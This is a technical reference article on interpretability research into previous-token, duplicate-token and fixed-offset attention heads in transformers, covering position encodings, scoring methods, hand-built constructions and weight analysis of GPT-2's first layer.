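# Previous-token, duplicate-token and fixed-offset attention heads in transformers

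## What these heads do and how they are recognised

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network that works on text cut into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks). The model predicts each token from the ones before it. Only its attention heads carry information from one token's position to another; its other parts work on one position at a time. A model may have from a dozen to many thousands of heads. What a head does is usually hard to describe, but some heads, mostly in early layers, follow rules that can be stated in a sentence. A *previous-token head* reads from the token immediately before the current one. A *fixed-offset head* reads from a constant number of tokens back, so the previous-token head is its simplest case. A *duplicate-token head* reads from earlier copies of the current token.

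None of these rules predicts much text by itself. A record of the preceding word is useful mainly because later layers can combine it with other information, and much of the research on these heads examines how they do this.

### Inside one attention head

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at every position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that does no computing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds for later layers to read, unless some layer deletes it. A single head works in a small part of this space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can add their results to the stream without much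 interference.

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four weight matrices, all fixed after training. Three of them turn the stream into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query at position $i$ meets the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Their dot product, scaled by the square root of the head's dimension $d_h$, is the attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

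$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

Finally the head averages the values with those weights, and the fourth matrix writes the result into the stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Because the softmax gives every token some weight, a head needs a large score gap to attend sharply to the previous token. Suppose a head at position 100 gives every token the same score except the previous one, whose score is higher by $g$. The previous token then receives an attention weight of $e^g/(e^g + 99)$. A gap of 2 gives it 7%, and a gap of about 6.8 gives it 90%. At position 1,000, a gap of 6.8 gives it only 47%, because the softmax includes ten times as many tokens. The same head can therefore attend sharply to the previous token early in a text and more diffusely later on.

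Elhage and colleagues regroup the four matrices into two. The product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, since the score is $x_i^T W_{QK} x_j$ up to scaling. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there and the form in which it writes it. The two are separable because, if a head's attention weights are held constant, its output is a linear function of its input and only the OV circuit matters. All three names defined above describe only the QK circuit.

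### How position enters the score

These formulas do not include position. In the first layer, two copies of the same word would therefore have identical keys, and a head could not tell an adjacent copy from one fifty tokens away. Models need another source of position information, and three methods for supplying it recur in the literature.

GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has learned absolute position embeddings. It learns one vector per position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer. The residual stream therefore carries position information that queries, keys and values can all use. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) point out in *Train Short, Test Long* that this method provides no vector for any position beyond the training length.

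Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, is now the most common choice, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). It adds nothing to the stream. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then, as *2D Rotary Position Embedding for Scene Text Recognition with Transformers* (2026) sets out,

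$$\langle R_m q,\; R_n k \rangle = \langle q,\; R_{n-m} k \rangle$$

so the score depends on position only through the distance $n-m$. The pairs turn at different speeds. With the usual settings the first turns by one radian per token and the last by close to a ten-thousandth of that. Some models rotate only part of each query and key; the unrotated rest, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, matches content regardless of distance, which is what a duplicate-token head needs. RoPE also leaves the values alone. A head in a GPT-2-style model can copy the position of an earlier token simply by copying that token's position vector, and a RoPE model offers no such vector to copy.

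The third method is ALiBi, from Press and colleagues, which uses no position vectors or rotations. It subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score, $s_{ij} - m(i-j)$, with a slope $m$ that differs from head to head and stays fixed during training. In a layer of eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. The penalty favours recent tokens but does not by itself make a previous-token head. With the steepest slope and otherwise equal scores, the current token gets 39% of the attention, the previous one 24% and the one before that 14%. A previous-token head also needs queries and keys that shift attention away from the current token.

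### Three patterns in one sentence

A head's attention weights on one text form a matrix, with a row for each reading position and a column for each position it might read from. The matrices below are idealised examples for the words "my cat saw her cat", with one token per word. A 1 shows where the rule places the attention weight, and a star marks a row in which the rule has no target.

```
      previous token         two tokens back        duplicate token
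      my cat saw her cat     my cat saw her cat     my cat saw her cat
my    *   .   .   .   .      *   .   .   .   .      *   .   .   .   .
cat   1   .   .   .   .      *   .   .   .   .      *   .   .   .   .
saw   .   1   .   .   .      1   .   .   .   .      *   .   .   .   .
her   .   .   1   .   .      .   1   .   .   .      *   .   .   .   .
cat   .   .   .   1   .      .   .   1   .   .      .   1   .   .   .
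```

In the drawing, fixed-offset heads make a diagonal stripe, and the duplicate-token head makes isolated marks wherever a word recurs. The stars mark cases where no token fits the head's pattern. Attention weights must sum to one, so the head still has to attend to something. Trained heads often attend to the first token of the text in these cases, so the drawing puts the stars there.

Transformers can also produce offsets larger than one without a dedicated head. If a previous-token head in one layer copies a word forward one position, and another in a later layer copies the result forward again, the word has moved two positions. In matrix terms, multiplying the first pattern by itself gives the stripe of the second (apart from the starred rows). Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest this mechanism may be why.

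### Scores on repeated random tokens

One sentence is a poor test of which rule a head follows, because two rules can happen to pick the same token. In the last row of the drawing, the offset-two head reads from "saw". An induction head, which reads from the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, would also read from "saw", because "saw" followed the first "cat".

Such coincidences are common in ordinary text because grammar keeps related words close together. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared heads in BERT, a model Google trained to fill in masked words, with a baseline that always guesses a fixed offset. For verb particles, such as the "up" in "give up", the baseline found the right verb 91.4% of the time by guessing the previous word. On such words, a head that tracks grammar and a head that tracks position produce nearly the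 same pattern.

Random tokens break the link. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, drew 100 tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary, wrote the sequence out twice in a row, and averaged attention weights over the 200 positions. No grammar or meaning remains, and every token in the second half has a copy exactly 100 places earlier. With $n$ for the total length and $m$ for the length of one half, the scores are:

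| Score | Average of | Over positions |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $a_{i,\,i-1}$ | $i = 2, \dots, n$ |
| Offset-$k$ | $a_{i,\,i-k}$ | $i = k+1, \dots, n$ |
| Duplicate-token | $a_{i,\,i-m}$ | second half only |
| Induction | $a_{i,\,i-m+1}$ | second half only |

Wang and colleagues use all of these scores except the offset-$k$ score, which extends their previous-token score to other offsets. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 2.5% on the first measure and 0.7% on the duplicate measure, so even modest scores stand out. With a single value of $m$, the duplicate score equals an offset-100 score, so distinguishing the two rules requires a second run with another length.

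In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, heads 2.2 and 4.11 (layer first, then head, counting from zero) have the two highest previous-token scores. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 have two of the three highest duplicate-token scores. Wang and colleagues had already identified all four by their effect on a task in ordinary English, so the random-token test was an independent check.

The test can also miss duplicate-token heads. Head 0.10 in the same model attends somewhat diffusely to earlier copies of names, and Wang and colleagues count it as a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head. On web text, it attends mostly to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when the current token is a repeated name. The test does not detect this behaviour because random tokens don't provide names in their usual context.

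The threshold for classifying a head is a matter of choice. Clark and colleagues identified heads that put more than 50% of their attention on the previous token on average. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, called a head positional if its *largest* weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. A head that always gave the previous token 30% and no other token more than 10% would meet Voita's criterion but not Clark's. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found a continuum when they measured induction heads, though with a clear group well above chance.

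### A pattern is not a function

All of these scores measure where a head attends, but not how much it moves from there. Clark and colleagues found that over half the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text segment, yet their gradient measurements suggest that changing this attention would barely change the model's output. They interpret the separator as a default target for attention. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues prefer to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at its source, which shows how large a vector the head moves.

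A score also does not show what the head copies. Two heads with the same previous-token stripe could have different OV circuits, one passing on the full identity of the word and the other only some property of it. In slightly larger models than the ones they analysed in detail, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

A head's output can serve a purpose that its name does not suggest. Induction heads are better known for predicting the next token, but in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, which picks the right name to end a sentence, they help to signal where a repeated name appeared earlier. Wang and colleagues labelled their duplicate-token heads from attention patterns and interventions. They acknowledged that they had not checked in the weights whether the QK circuit compares token identities or whether the OV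 circuit copies position.

### How a later head uses the tag

The best-understood use of a previous-token head is in induction, the completion of a pattern A B … A with B. For example, after reading "my cat saw her cat", the model predicts "saw". Induction takes two heads in different layers.

In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from "saw" to "cat" and adds $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{cat}}$ to the residual stream at "saw". That position now holds the vector for "saw" plus a tag indicating that the previous token was "cat". Because the OV circuit has transformed the copied vector, later layers can distinguish this tag from the vector for the token "cat" itself.

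The second step happens at the final "cat". A head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. Its key matrix, however, picks up the tags. Leaving out the scaling, the part of the score that matters is

$$x_{\text{cat}}^T \; W_Q^T W_K \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \; x_{\text{cat}}$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the earlier head and the other matrices to the later one. If the product in the middle gives high values when the tokens on either side are the same, attention goes to positions whose *preceding* token was "cat". Here that is "saw". The later head's own OV circuit then copies "saw" into the prediction. Take away the tag and let the keys carry each position's own token, and the same query would find the first "cat" instead, which is the duplicate-token pattern.

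Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, in which an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's keys. In Q-composition, it becomes part of the later head's queries. In V-composition, the later head copies onward what the earlier one wrote, as in the two-step relay described above. Induction of this kind needs at least two layers, and Olsson and colleagues note that one-layer models do not develop induction heads. They also stress that the rule works for any A and B. It does not depend on word pairs memorised in training, so it still works on random tokens.

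The previous-token head that Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer model attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back, so the tag it writes must be a blend. Such a head can still support a sharp induction head. In a made-up example, the weights are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and a pure tag would raise the later head's score by 10. The blended tag raises the score by 7 at the right position and by 1.5 at each of the two neighbouring ones. After the softmax, all else equal, this difference of 5.5 gives the right position about 245 times as much attention as either neighbour.

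After publication, the team found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams. The corrected diagram still has the previous-token head at the centre, but two of the induction heads also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

### From translation models to circuits

Researchers described positional heads some years before anyone linked them to induction. Voita and colleagues studied translation models whose encoders, which read the source sentence, had 48 heads each. The positional heads attended to the word before or the word after, with an average largest weight above 0.8, and ranked among the most important heads for translation. When the team trained a model to switch off as many heads as it could, it switched off those with recognisable roles last. On one English–Russian dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality,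 by 0.15 points from about 30.

Clark and colleagues found similar stripes in BERT. Of its 144 heads, four put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five on the next one. Next-token heads are possible in BERT and translation encoders because their tokens can attend to later ones, unlike tokens in models that generate text.

Neither team traced what later layers did with the output. Elhage and colleagues later did so by working out the induction mechanism from the weights of very small attention-only models. Wang and colleagues then did so in GPT-2 small, where they found previous-token and duplicate-token heads in a 26-head circuit. Both kinds were standard entries in lists of known heads by the time Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

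Previous-token and duplicate-token heads may each have a single job, or they may only be the most visible of many heads that share a job, each doing part of it alongside other work. Some early evidence from pruning fits the first view, since the heads that survive to the end look like real units. But in the same experiments, as the number of heads shrank, some positional heads also began to track grammar. Ferrando and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 small in which most heads did several things and only around 10% had a single task.

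Attention patterns alone cannot settle this question. Mathematical constructions show how cleanly one head could do the job, and the weights of trained models show how close real heads come. Surveys show whether the same heads appear across models. Researchers can remove or replace a head's output to measure how much depended on that head and how much the other heads compensate. Training theory and small synthetic tasks help show whether gradient descent tends to give each offset its own head. Some architectures supply the previous token by other means, so researchers can check whether the heads still form when the model doesn't need them. The most direct evidence comes from splitting the weights into parts smaller than a head, since those parts may cross the boundaries between heads.

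## Mathematical constructions: how attention can pick out a fixed offset

A construction is a set of weights that a researcher picks by hand, along with a proof of what a head with those weights does. Constructions show whether one head is enough to pick out a fixed offset and how large its attention scores have to be. Both answers depend on how the model encodes position.

### A head built from one rotating pair

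RoPE rotates the fastest pair of coordinates in each query and key by one radian per token. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (2026) that this pair alone is enough to select an offset. They study sequences in which each number is a weighted sum of the previous few, modulo a prime, so their network needs heads that fetch values from fixed distances back.

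Suppose every token's vector has the same constant in one coordinate. The query and key matrices can read that coordinate and ignore the rest, so every token produces the same query and the same key. Let the key point along angle 0 and the query along angle $-k$, where $k$ is the offset wanted. RoPE then turns the key at position $j$ to angle $j$, and the query at position $i$ to angle $i-k$. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so

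$$s_{ij} = \beta \cos(i - j - k)$$

where $\beta$ is the product of the lengths after the usual scaling. Whatever the tokens are, the score peaks at $j = i-k$.

To bound how sharply the head attends in a context of at most $N$ tokens, Chen and colleagues take the smallest value of $1-\cos u$ over whole numbers $u$ from 1 to $N$, and call it $\Delta_N$. Every other token sits some whole number of steps from the target, so its score falls short by at least $\beta\Delta_N$. Adding up at most $N$ such tokens gives

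$$a_{i,\,i-k} \;\ge\; 1 - N e^{-\beta \Delta_N}$$

No nonzero whole number of radians equals a whole number of full turns, so $\Delta_N$ is always positive, and a large enough $\beta$ brings the weight arbitrarily close to one. But the $\beta$ required can be very large. With $k=1$ and $\beta=10$, the scores are as follows.

| Token | Radians from target | Score | Weight relative to the previous token |
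|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 5.4 | 1% |
| Previous | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Two back | 1 | 5.4 | 1% |
| Seven back | 6 | 9.6 | 67% |
| Eight back | 7 | 7.5 | 9% |
| 45 back | 44 | 9.998 | 99.8% |

The head separates the previous token from its neighbours very well. But the token seven back is 6 radians from the previous token, which is nearly a full turn (about 6.28 radians), so it gets two thirds as much attention. The token 45 back gets almost as much attention as the previous token, because the 44 radians between them are very close to seven full turns. At position 100, the previous token gets only about 8% of the attention.

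In theory, raising $\beta$ solves this. To guarantee 90% of the attention in contexts of up to 100 tokens, the bound requires a $\beta$ of about 44,000. For 1,000 tokens it requires about five billion, because 710 radians is within 0.0001 radians of 113 full turns. Even with a tighter bound, $\beta$ would have to be more than a billion just to keep the weight on the token 711 positions back at or below a ninth of the target's.

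### Several frequencies at once

The practical remedy is to use more pairs. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, give the general form. Take any nonzero vector $\psi$ as the query for every token, and as the key take $\psi$ with each of its pairs turned forward by $k$ steps. If pair $m$ turns by $\theta_m$ radians per token, the score before scaling is

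$$\sum_m \lVert \psi_m \rVert^2 \cos\big((i-j-k)\,\theta_m\big)$$

The target is the only position where all the cosines equal 1. As $\psi$ gets longer, every other score falls further below the target's, so the attention weight on the target approaches 1. A single RoPE head can therefore form an arbitrarily sharp previous-token pattern for sequences up to any length fixed in advance. The same construction can put the peak at any distance, which undercuts a common belief that RoPE is useful because it weakens attention with distance.

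With several pairs, a false match at one frequency is usually a mismatch at another. Suppose a head splits the same $\beta$ of 10 equally among four pairs that turn by 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 radians per token, the four fastest in a 64-dimensional head. The score of the token seven back drops from 9.6 to −2.6, so it gets practically no attention. But the peak becomes blunter, because the scores of the current token and the token two back rise from 5.4 to 7.6, which gives each about 9% of the target's weight. Doubling $\beta$ to 20 brings that below 1%, and is a far smaller change than raising $\beta$ into the billions.

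Slow pairs blunt the peak much more. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) calculates the case where all pairs contribute equally, with the usual settings. One step from the target, the score is still 97% of the maximum. Four or more steps away, it never exceeds about 75%. So a head that has to tell adjacent tokens apart should rely on its fast pairs and use enough of them to rule out false matches.

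### What a head cannot do without position

Barbero and colleagues also prove the opposite for a head with no position encoding. Their strict definition of the pattern requires that, for any $\epsilon > 0$, the head can give the previous token more than $1-\epsilon$ of its attention at every position up to some maximum length.

The counterexample is a start marker followed by the same word twice. The two copies have identical keys, so neither can get more than half of the attention from the third position. With more copies in a row, the limit is even lower. The same argument rules out a "diagonal" head, one that attends only to the current token. The problem also occurs without repetition. In "my cat saw" and "cat my saw", the last word gives "cat" the same weight, although "cat" is the previous token only in the first.

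The proof assumes that the head works in isolation and that identical tokens have identical vectors when they reach it. That holds in the first layer, before any attention has taken place. The proof already includes the causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. The mask doesn't order the earlier tokens, so it doesn't help a first-layer head.

The causal mask can help a later layer. If a first-layer head attends equally to every position up to the current one and copies a marker that only the start token carries, then position $i$, counting from 1, receives $1/i$ of the marker. The two identical words now have different vectors, so the next layer can in principle tell them apart. The signal is faint, since $1/99$ and $1/100$ differ by only about 0.0001. Barbero and colleagues make no claim about stacked layers. They cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that transformers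 without position encoding can recover absolute position through the mask, but they doubt its practical value because it relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some network can compute a function but not that a network of reasonable size can.

Absolute position also gets into models that use RoPE, even though RoPE attention scores should depend only on the distance between tokens. According to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), trained RoPE models readily distinguish a token at position 50 from the same token at position 100. The causal mask treats positions unequally. The first position can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own token.

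Barbero and colleagues' training runs give a rough idea of how well a whole network performs without position encoding. They used Wikipedia to train models with the architecture of Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.46 with RoPE and 4.86 with no position encoding. The second model is clearly worse but still functional. We can't tell from perplexity whether it formed previous-token heads in its later layers.

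### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

Gemma 7B has 16 heads per layer and 128 rotating pairs per head. Barbero and colleagues measured the length of each pair in the queries and keys, averaging over ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs were much longer on average, so they could influence the scores most. In the first layer, two heads stood out for using the fastest pairs. Head 8 is a previous-token head, and head 5 is a diagonal head. The last layer has another diagonal head. The team found that heavy use of the fastest pairs was a very consistent sign of a positional head.

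Barbero and colleagues then checked how closely the weights follow the construction. After scaling, the attention score can be at most the product of the query's and key's lengths, and it reaches that maximum when the query and the rotated key line up perfectly. The first-layer diagonal head reached roughly 70–80% of the maximum, while the previous-token head reached only 18–45% on the seven tokens they list. They expected a larger gap for the previous-token head because it also has to learn the one-step rotation. They call the learned construction strikingly similar to their own, which seems fair for the diagonal heads, but "loosely similar" would better describe the previous-token head.

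The head still separates the previous token from the current one well. On the same seven tokens, the previous token scores between 14 and 35 and the current token between −1.5 and 5.2, with a lead of more than 10 each time. A lead of 10 over *every* other token would give the previous token 96% of the attention even at position 1,000, but these measurements don't cover tokens further back.

It is less clear that a model needs the fastest pairs. In another of the Gemma 2B runs, Barbero and colleagues left the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 4.459, against 4.463 for ordinary RoPE, and it was only slightly worse than ordinary RoPE's on a second dataset, which consisted of instructions. The fastest pair still rotating in that model turns by 0.1 radians per token, so it gives a token next to the target 99.5% of the target's score. Either the model's positional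 heads use enormous scores, or the model finds the previous token some other way, perhaps over several layers.

The team repeated part of the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose slowest rotations are much slower. They show a diagonal head in its last layer that favours fast pairs, but they don't show a previous-token head. Their detailed evidence that a trained previous-token head resembles the construction therefore comes from one head in one model.

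### Which encodings reach which offsets

Singh and colleagues compared encodings on a task that needs only a fixed offset. A model with one layer and one head receives a string of random tokens and must output the one $k$ places before the last. There are 20 possible tokens, so random guessing is right 5% of the time. They trained on strings of 8 to 16 tokens and tested on strings of up to 48.

The RoPE head attended most to the correct offset in every run and at every length. The encoding makes scores depend only on distance, so lengthening the string doesn't change the score at a given offset. The peak gets lower, however, as the softmax includes more tokens. At offset two, attention on the target fell from 83% at length 12 to 69% at length 48, while accuracy stayed at 100%. At offset one, accuracy fell to 83%.

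A second scheme, from Google's T5 model, adds a learned number to each attention score based on the distance between the two tokens, with one number shared by all long distances. It can also select any offset, but its attention to that offset weakens faster because every additional distant token gets the same share. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44% as the strings grew. Learned absolute position embeddings, as in GPT-2, did worst. Their accuracy dropped to about 7% once the strings were longer than any in training, because training never updates the vectors for later positions.

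With ALiBi, the fixed distance penalty, accuracy was about 97% at every length for offset one but only 11–13% for offset two, where the head still attended one token back.

In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove that ALiBi fails at offset two. The reason is that ALiBi's penalty is linear in distance, so a head using position alone can give its highest score only to the current token or, if the slope is reversed, to the first token. This rules out every token in between, including the previous one, so their proof makes ALiBi's success at offset one look puzzling.

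Attention must therefore depend partly on token identity. A head can learn to give a low score to any token that matches the current one, which shifts attention from the current token to its nearest neighbour. This should fail when the previous token is the same as the current one, which happens one time in 20 in Singh and colleagues' data. Their 97% is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Han and colleagues deliberately used a small vocabulary with many repeats so that token identity could not reveal position, which may be why none of their own one-layer, one-head ALiBi models generalised to longer inputs.

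Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in their RoPE head at offset one, even though this is the simplest case in theory. The attention score from the part of the queries and keys that all tokens share peaks at the *current* token, and a token-dependent term then lowers that token's score. At offsets two to five, the shared part's score peaks exactly where the construction puts it.

Han and colleagues also give a general condition for a rule to survive on longer inputs. They consider heads whose scores depend only on distance and have a single highest value. Such a head gets an ever larger share of the new positions right, approaching all of them, exactly when two things hold:

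- The task asks for the same offset at all but a vanishing share of positions.
- The encoding can place its peak at that offset using weights that also solve the training length.

With RoPE, finding the previous token or the one three back meets the theory's condition. Copying the first half of a sequence into the second half does not, because the distance to look back grows with the sequence. The experiments covered 35 combinations of encoding and task in small one-head transformers. A score computed before training, from the encoding and the task alone, perfectly separated the six combinations that generalised from the 29 that did not. The theory covers only position, so it does not apply to heads that match tokens by content, such as induction heads.

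### Offsets that depend on a token

A fixed-offset head can use its offset at only some positions. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) build an "attention chooser", which attends $k$ tokens back when the current token is of a chosen kind and to the first token otherwise. They use it for graph problems where the input lists each edge as a source, a destination and an end marker. At each marker, one chooser fetches the source from two tokens back and another fetches the destination from one token back, so the marker holds both ends of its edge.

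Their main version uses sinusoidal encodings, fixed sines and cosines that the model adds to each token's vector, and they also give one for RoPE. If $p_i$ is the position vector at position $i$, the score is proportional to

$$\langle p_i,\, p_{j+k}\rangle + \xi\, c_i\, \langle p_1,\, p_j\rangle$$

Here $c_i$ is 0 when the current token is the chosen one and at least 1 otherwise. The first term peaks $k$ tokens back. For any other token, the second term, which peaks at the first position, dominates if $\xi$ is large enough. Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model on the task. In the first-layer attention map they show, the end markers attend almost entirely to the source and destination.

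*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that uses orthogonal position vectors. A token in the chosen set gives its target position a score of $\beta$ and every other position a score of zero, while any other token gives the first position a score of at least $2\beta$. At position $i$, at most $i e^{-\beta}$ of the attention goes to unintended positions, so a $\beta$ of 12 keeps the error below 1% at position 1,000, whereas the single RoPE pair needed a $\beta$ in the billions. However, the queries and keys need more dimensions than there are positions, and real heads have a few hundred at most.

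Gemma 7B contains a related trained head whose condition is on the earlier token. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7 and the start marker about 2, while other tokens score around zero or below. The fast-rotating pairs pick out the previous position, and one slow-rotating pair gives the start marker a higher score than other tokens. That slow pair makes about a quarter turn over 8,000 tokens, the longest input Gemma accepts, so the start marker would eventually lose this advantage on much longer inputs.

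### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may settle on others. With sinusoidal encodings, some choice of weights picks the previous token at every length. But when Han and colleagues fitted the positional scores at the training length, the result picked the previous token at only 45% of the new positions by length 60 and 34% by length 128. Anand and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based training would find their weights. Singh and colleagues show that, for RoPE, only the alignment used in their construction gives the target the highest average score that the head's shared components allow. Their trained heads come close to it at offsets two and three, though the paper does not prove that training has to reach it.

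The constructions also give each job to a single head, but trained models may not. In another of Singh and colleagues' tasks, the last token indicates whether to fetch the token one back or three back. A one-head model learned both. A two-head model was just as accurate at the training lengths, but neither head's average query and key accounted for the three-back case any longer. Splitting a model of fixed width into more heads also gives each head fewer rotating pairs, which makes its attention peak less sharp. At offset two and length 48, average peak attention was 69% with one head and 30% with four.

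## Reading the weights: position and token identity in the attention score

The hand-built heads of the previous section respond only to position. Trained heads usually respond to content as well, and in the first layer of GPT-2 the weights show how much each contributes, because the input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector that no earlier layer has mixed. *Simply reverse engineering gpt2-small layer 0 part 1* points out that when a head is observed on chosen texts, a regularity in its behaviour may come from the texts and not from the model. Reading the weights also avoids this problem.

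### Six terms in one score

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) splits every first-layer attention score into six parts without running the model. GPT-2 adds the token vector $e_i$ at position $i$ to the position vector $p_i$, then applies LayerNorm to the sum before passing it to the attention heads. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and applies a fixed scaling and shift. Everything except the division can be folded into each head's weight matrices, so the head in effect works on $(e_i + p_i)/\sigma_i$.

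GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. It gives each earlier token a score that is the same whatever the current token is. With $b = W_K^T b_Q$, the score before the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i + p_i)^T\, W_{QK}\, (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^T (e_j + p_j)}{\sigma_j}$$

The keys also have a bias, but it adds the same amount to every score in a row, so the softmax cancels it. Multiplying out the brackets gives the six terms.

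| Term | Numerator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token | $e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$ | How well the earlier token matches the current one |
| Position–position | $p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$ | How well the earlier position matches the current one |
| Token–position | $e_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$ | Which positions the current token favours |
| Position–token | $p_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j$ | Which tokens the current position favours |
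| Token only | $b^T e_j$ | How much attention a token attracts from anywhere |
| Position only | $b^T p_j$ | How much attention a position attracts from anywhere |

A duplicate-token head needs a token–token term that is large when the two tokens are the same. A head with a strict fixed offset needs the position–position term, because no other term contains both positions. The position-only term doesn't depend on where the current token is, so it can't select the token one or two positions back. Combined with the causal mask, it can still favour recent tokens.

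### How position favours nearby tokens

Kamoda and colleagues looked most closely at heads 1 and 7 of layer 0 (0.1 and 0.7) and found that the position-only term in both rises almost in a straight line along the context. Because the mask hides later tokens, the highest remaining scores at almost every position belong to the most recent tokens. GPT-2 has therefore learned an effect similar to the distance penalty that ALiBi builds in.

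By contrast, the position–position term, plotted from position 500, rises and falls in waves across the context, with high values close to the current token. Adding the two terms and applying the softmax concentrates attention on nearby tokens and almost removes the waves, because the softmax exponentiates the scores. GPT-2's heads have 64 dimensions, so the model divides raw scores by 8. A distant crest with a raw score 40 lower than the near one is 5 lower after this division, and gets less than 1% as much attention.

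These two terms make a head attend to tokens nearby but, like ALiBi's penalty, they don't by themselves make a previous-token head.

The first and last positions are exceptions. The first position vector has an exceptionally large variance, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number there. This brings the negative raw score closer to zero, which lifts it above its neighbours. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this is how GPT-2 makes the first token a default target for heads that have no more relevant token to attend to. In some heads the effect fades as the context grows, because the rising position-only term eventually gives nearby tokens higher scores than the first. The last position, number 1,023 counting from zero, has a position–position term that is flat around zero, probably because the model is never trained to predict the token after it.

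### Matching copies and matching partners

The token–token terms of heads 1 and 7 have little in common. Kamoda and colleagues plotted head 1's term for a random sample of the vocabulary and found a clear diagonal line, because each token scores highest against itself. Head 1 is one of Wang and colleagues' duplicate-token heads, and the weights confirm that its QK circuit compares token identities.

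The current token always matches itself, so a head with this term attends to the current token when there is no earlier copy. When there is one, it and the current token have the same numerator in the token–token term, and the other terms largely determine how the head splits its attention between them.

Head 7's token–token term is high for tokens that belong together in a fixed order, and it has no diagonal. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". When "iens" is the current token, " sap" scores highest of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary (the space marks the start of a word), and "Al", which completes "Aliens", comes second. The top token is "Tok" for "yo", " North" for " Korea" and " Albert" for " Einstein". Detokenization, the joining of word pieces into one representation, combines this matching with the bias towards nearby tokens.

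To measure the tendency across the vocabulary, the team ranked all possible earlier tokens by their token–token score with each current token, then compared the ranking with counts of two-token sequences in a large collection of web text. They summarised the match as an AUROC, which is 1 if the most frequent partners all rank highest and 0.5 for a random ranking. Head 7 had the highest average of the twelve heads, at 0.88, while head 11 averaged 0.81 and head 6 averaged 0.79. Seven heads scored above 0.6, so several heads prefer likely partners, to varying degrees. The measure counts every frequent pair, not just pieces of the same word, so it includes names such as "Michael Jackson" and presumably ordinary pairs of function words.

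Head 1 averaged 0.40 and head 5 averaged 0.29, so frequent partners tended to score lower than other tokens. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found that head 5 is the strongest duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, with 72% of its attention on the earlier copy. Heads that attend to copies are therefore at the opposite end of the scale from heads that attend to partners.

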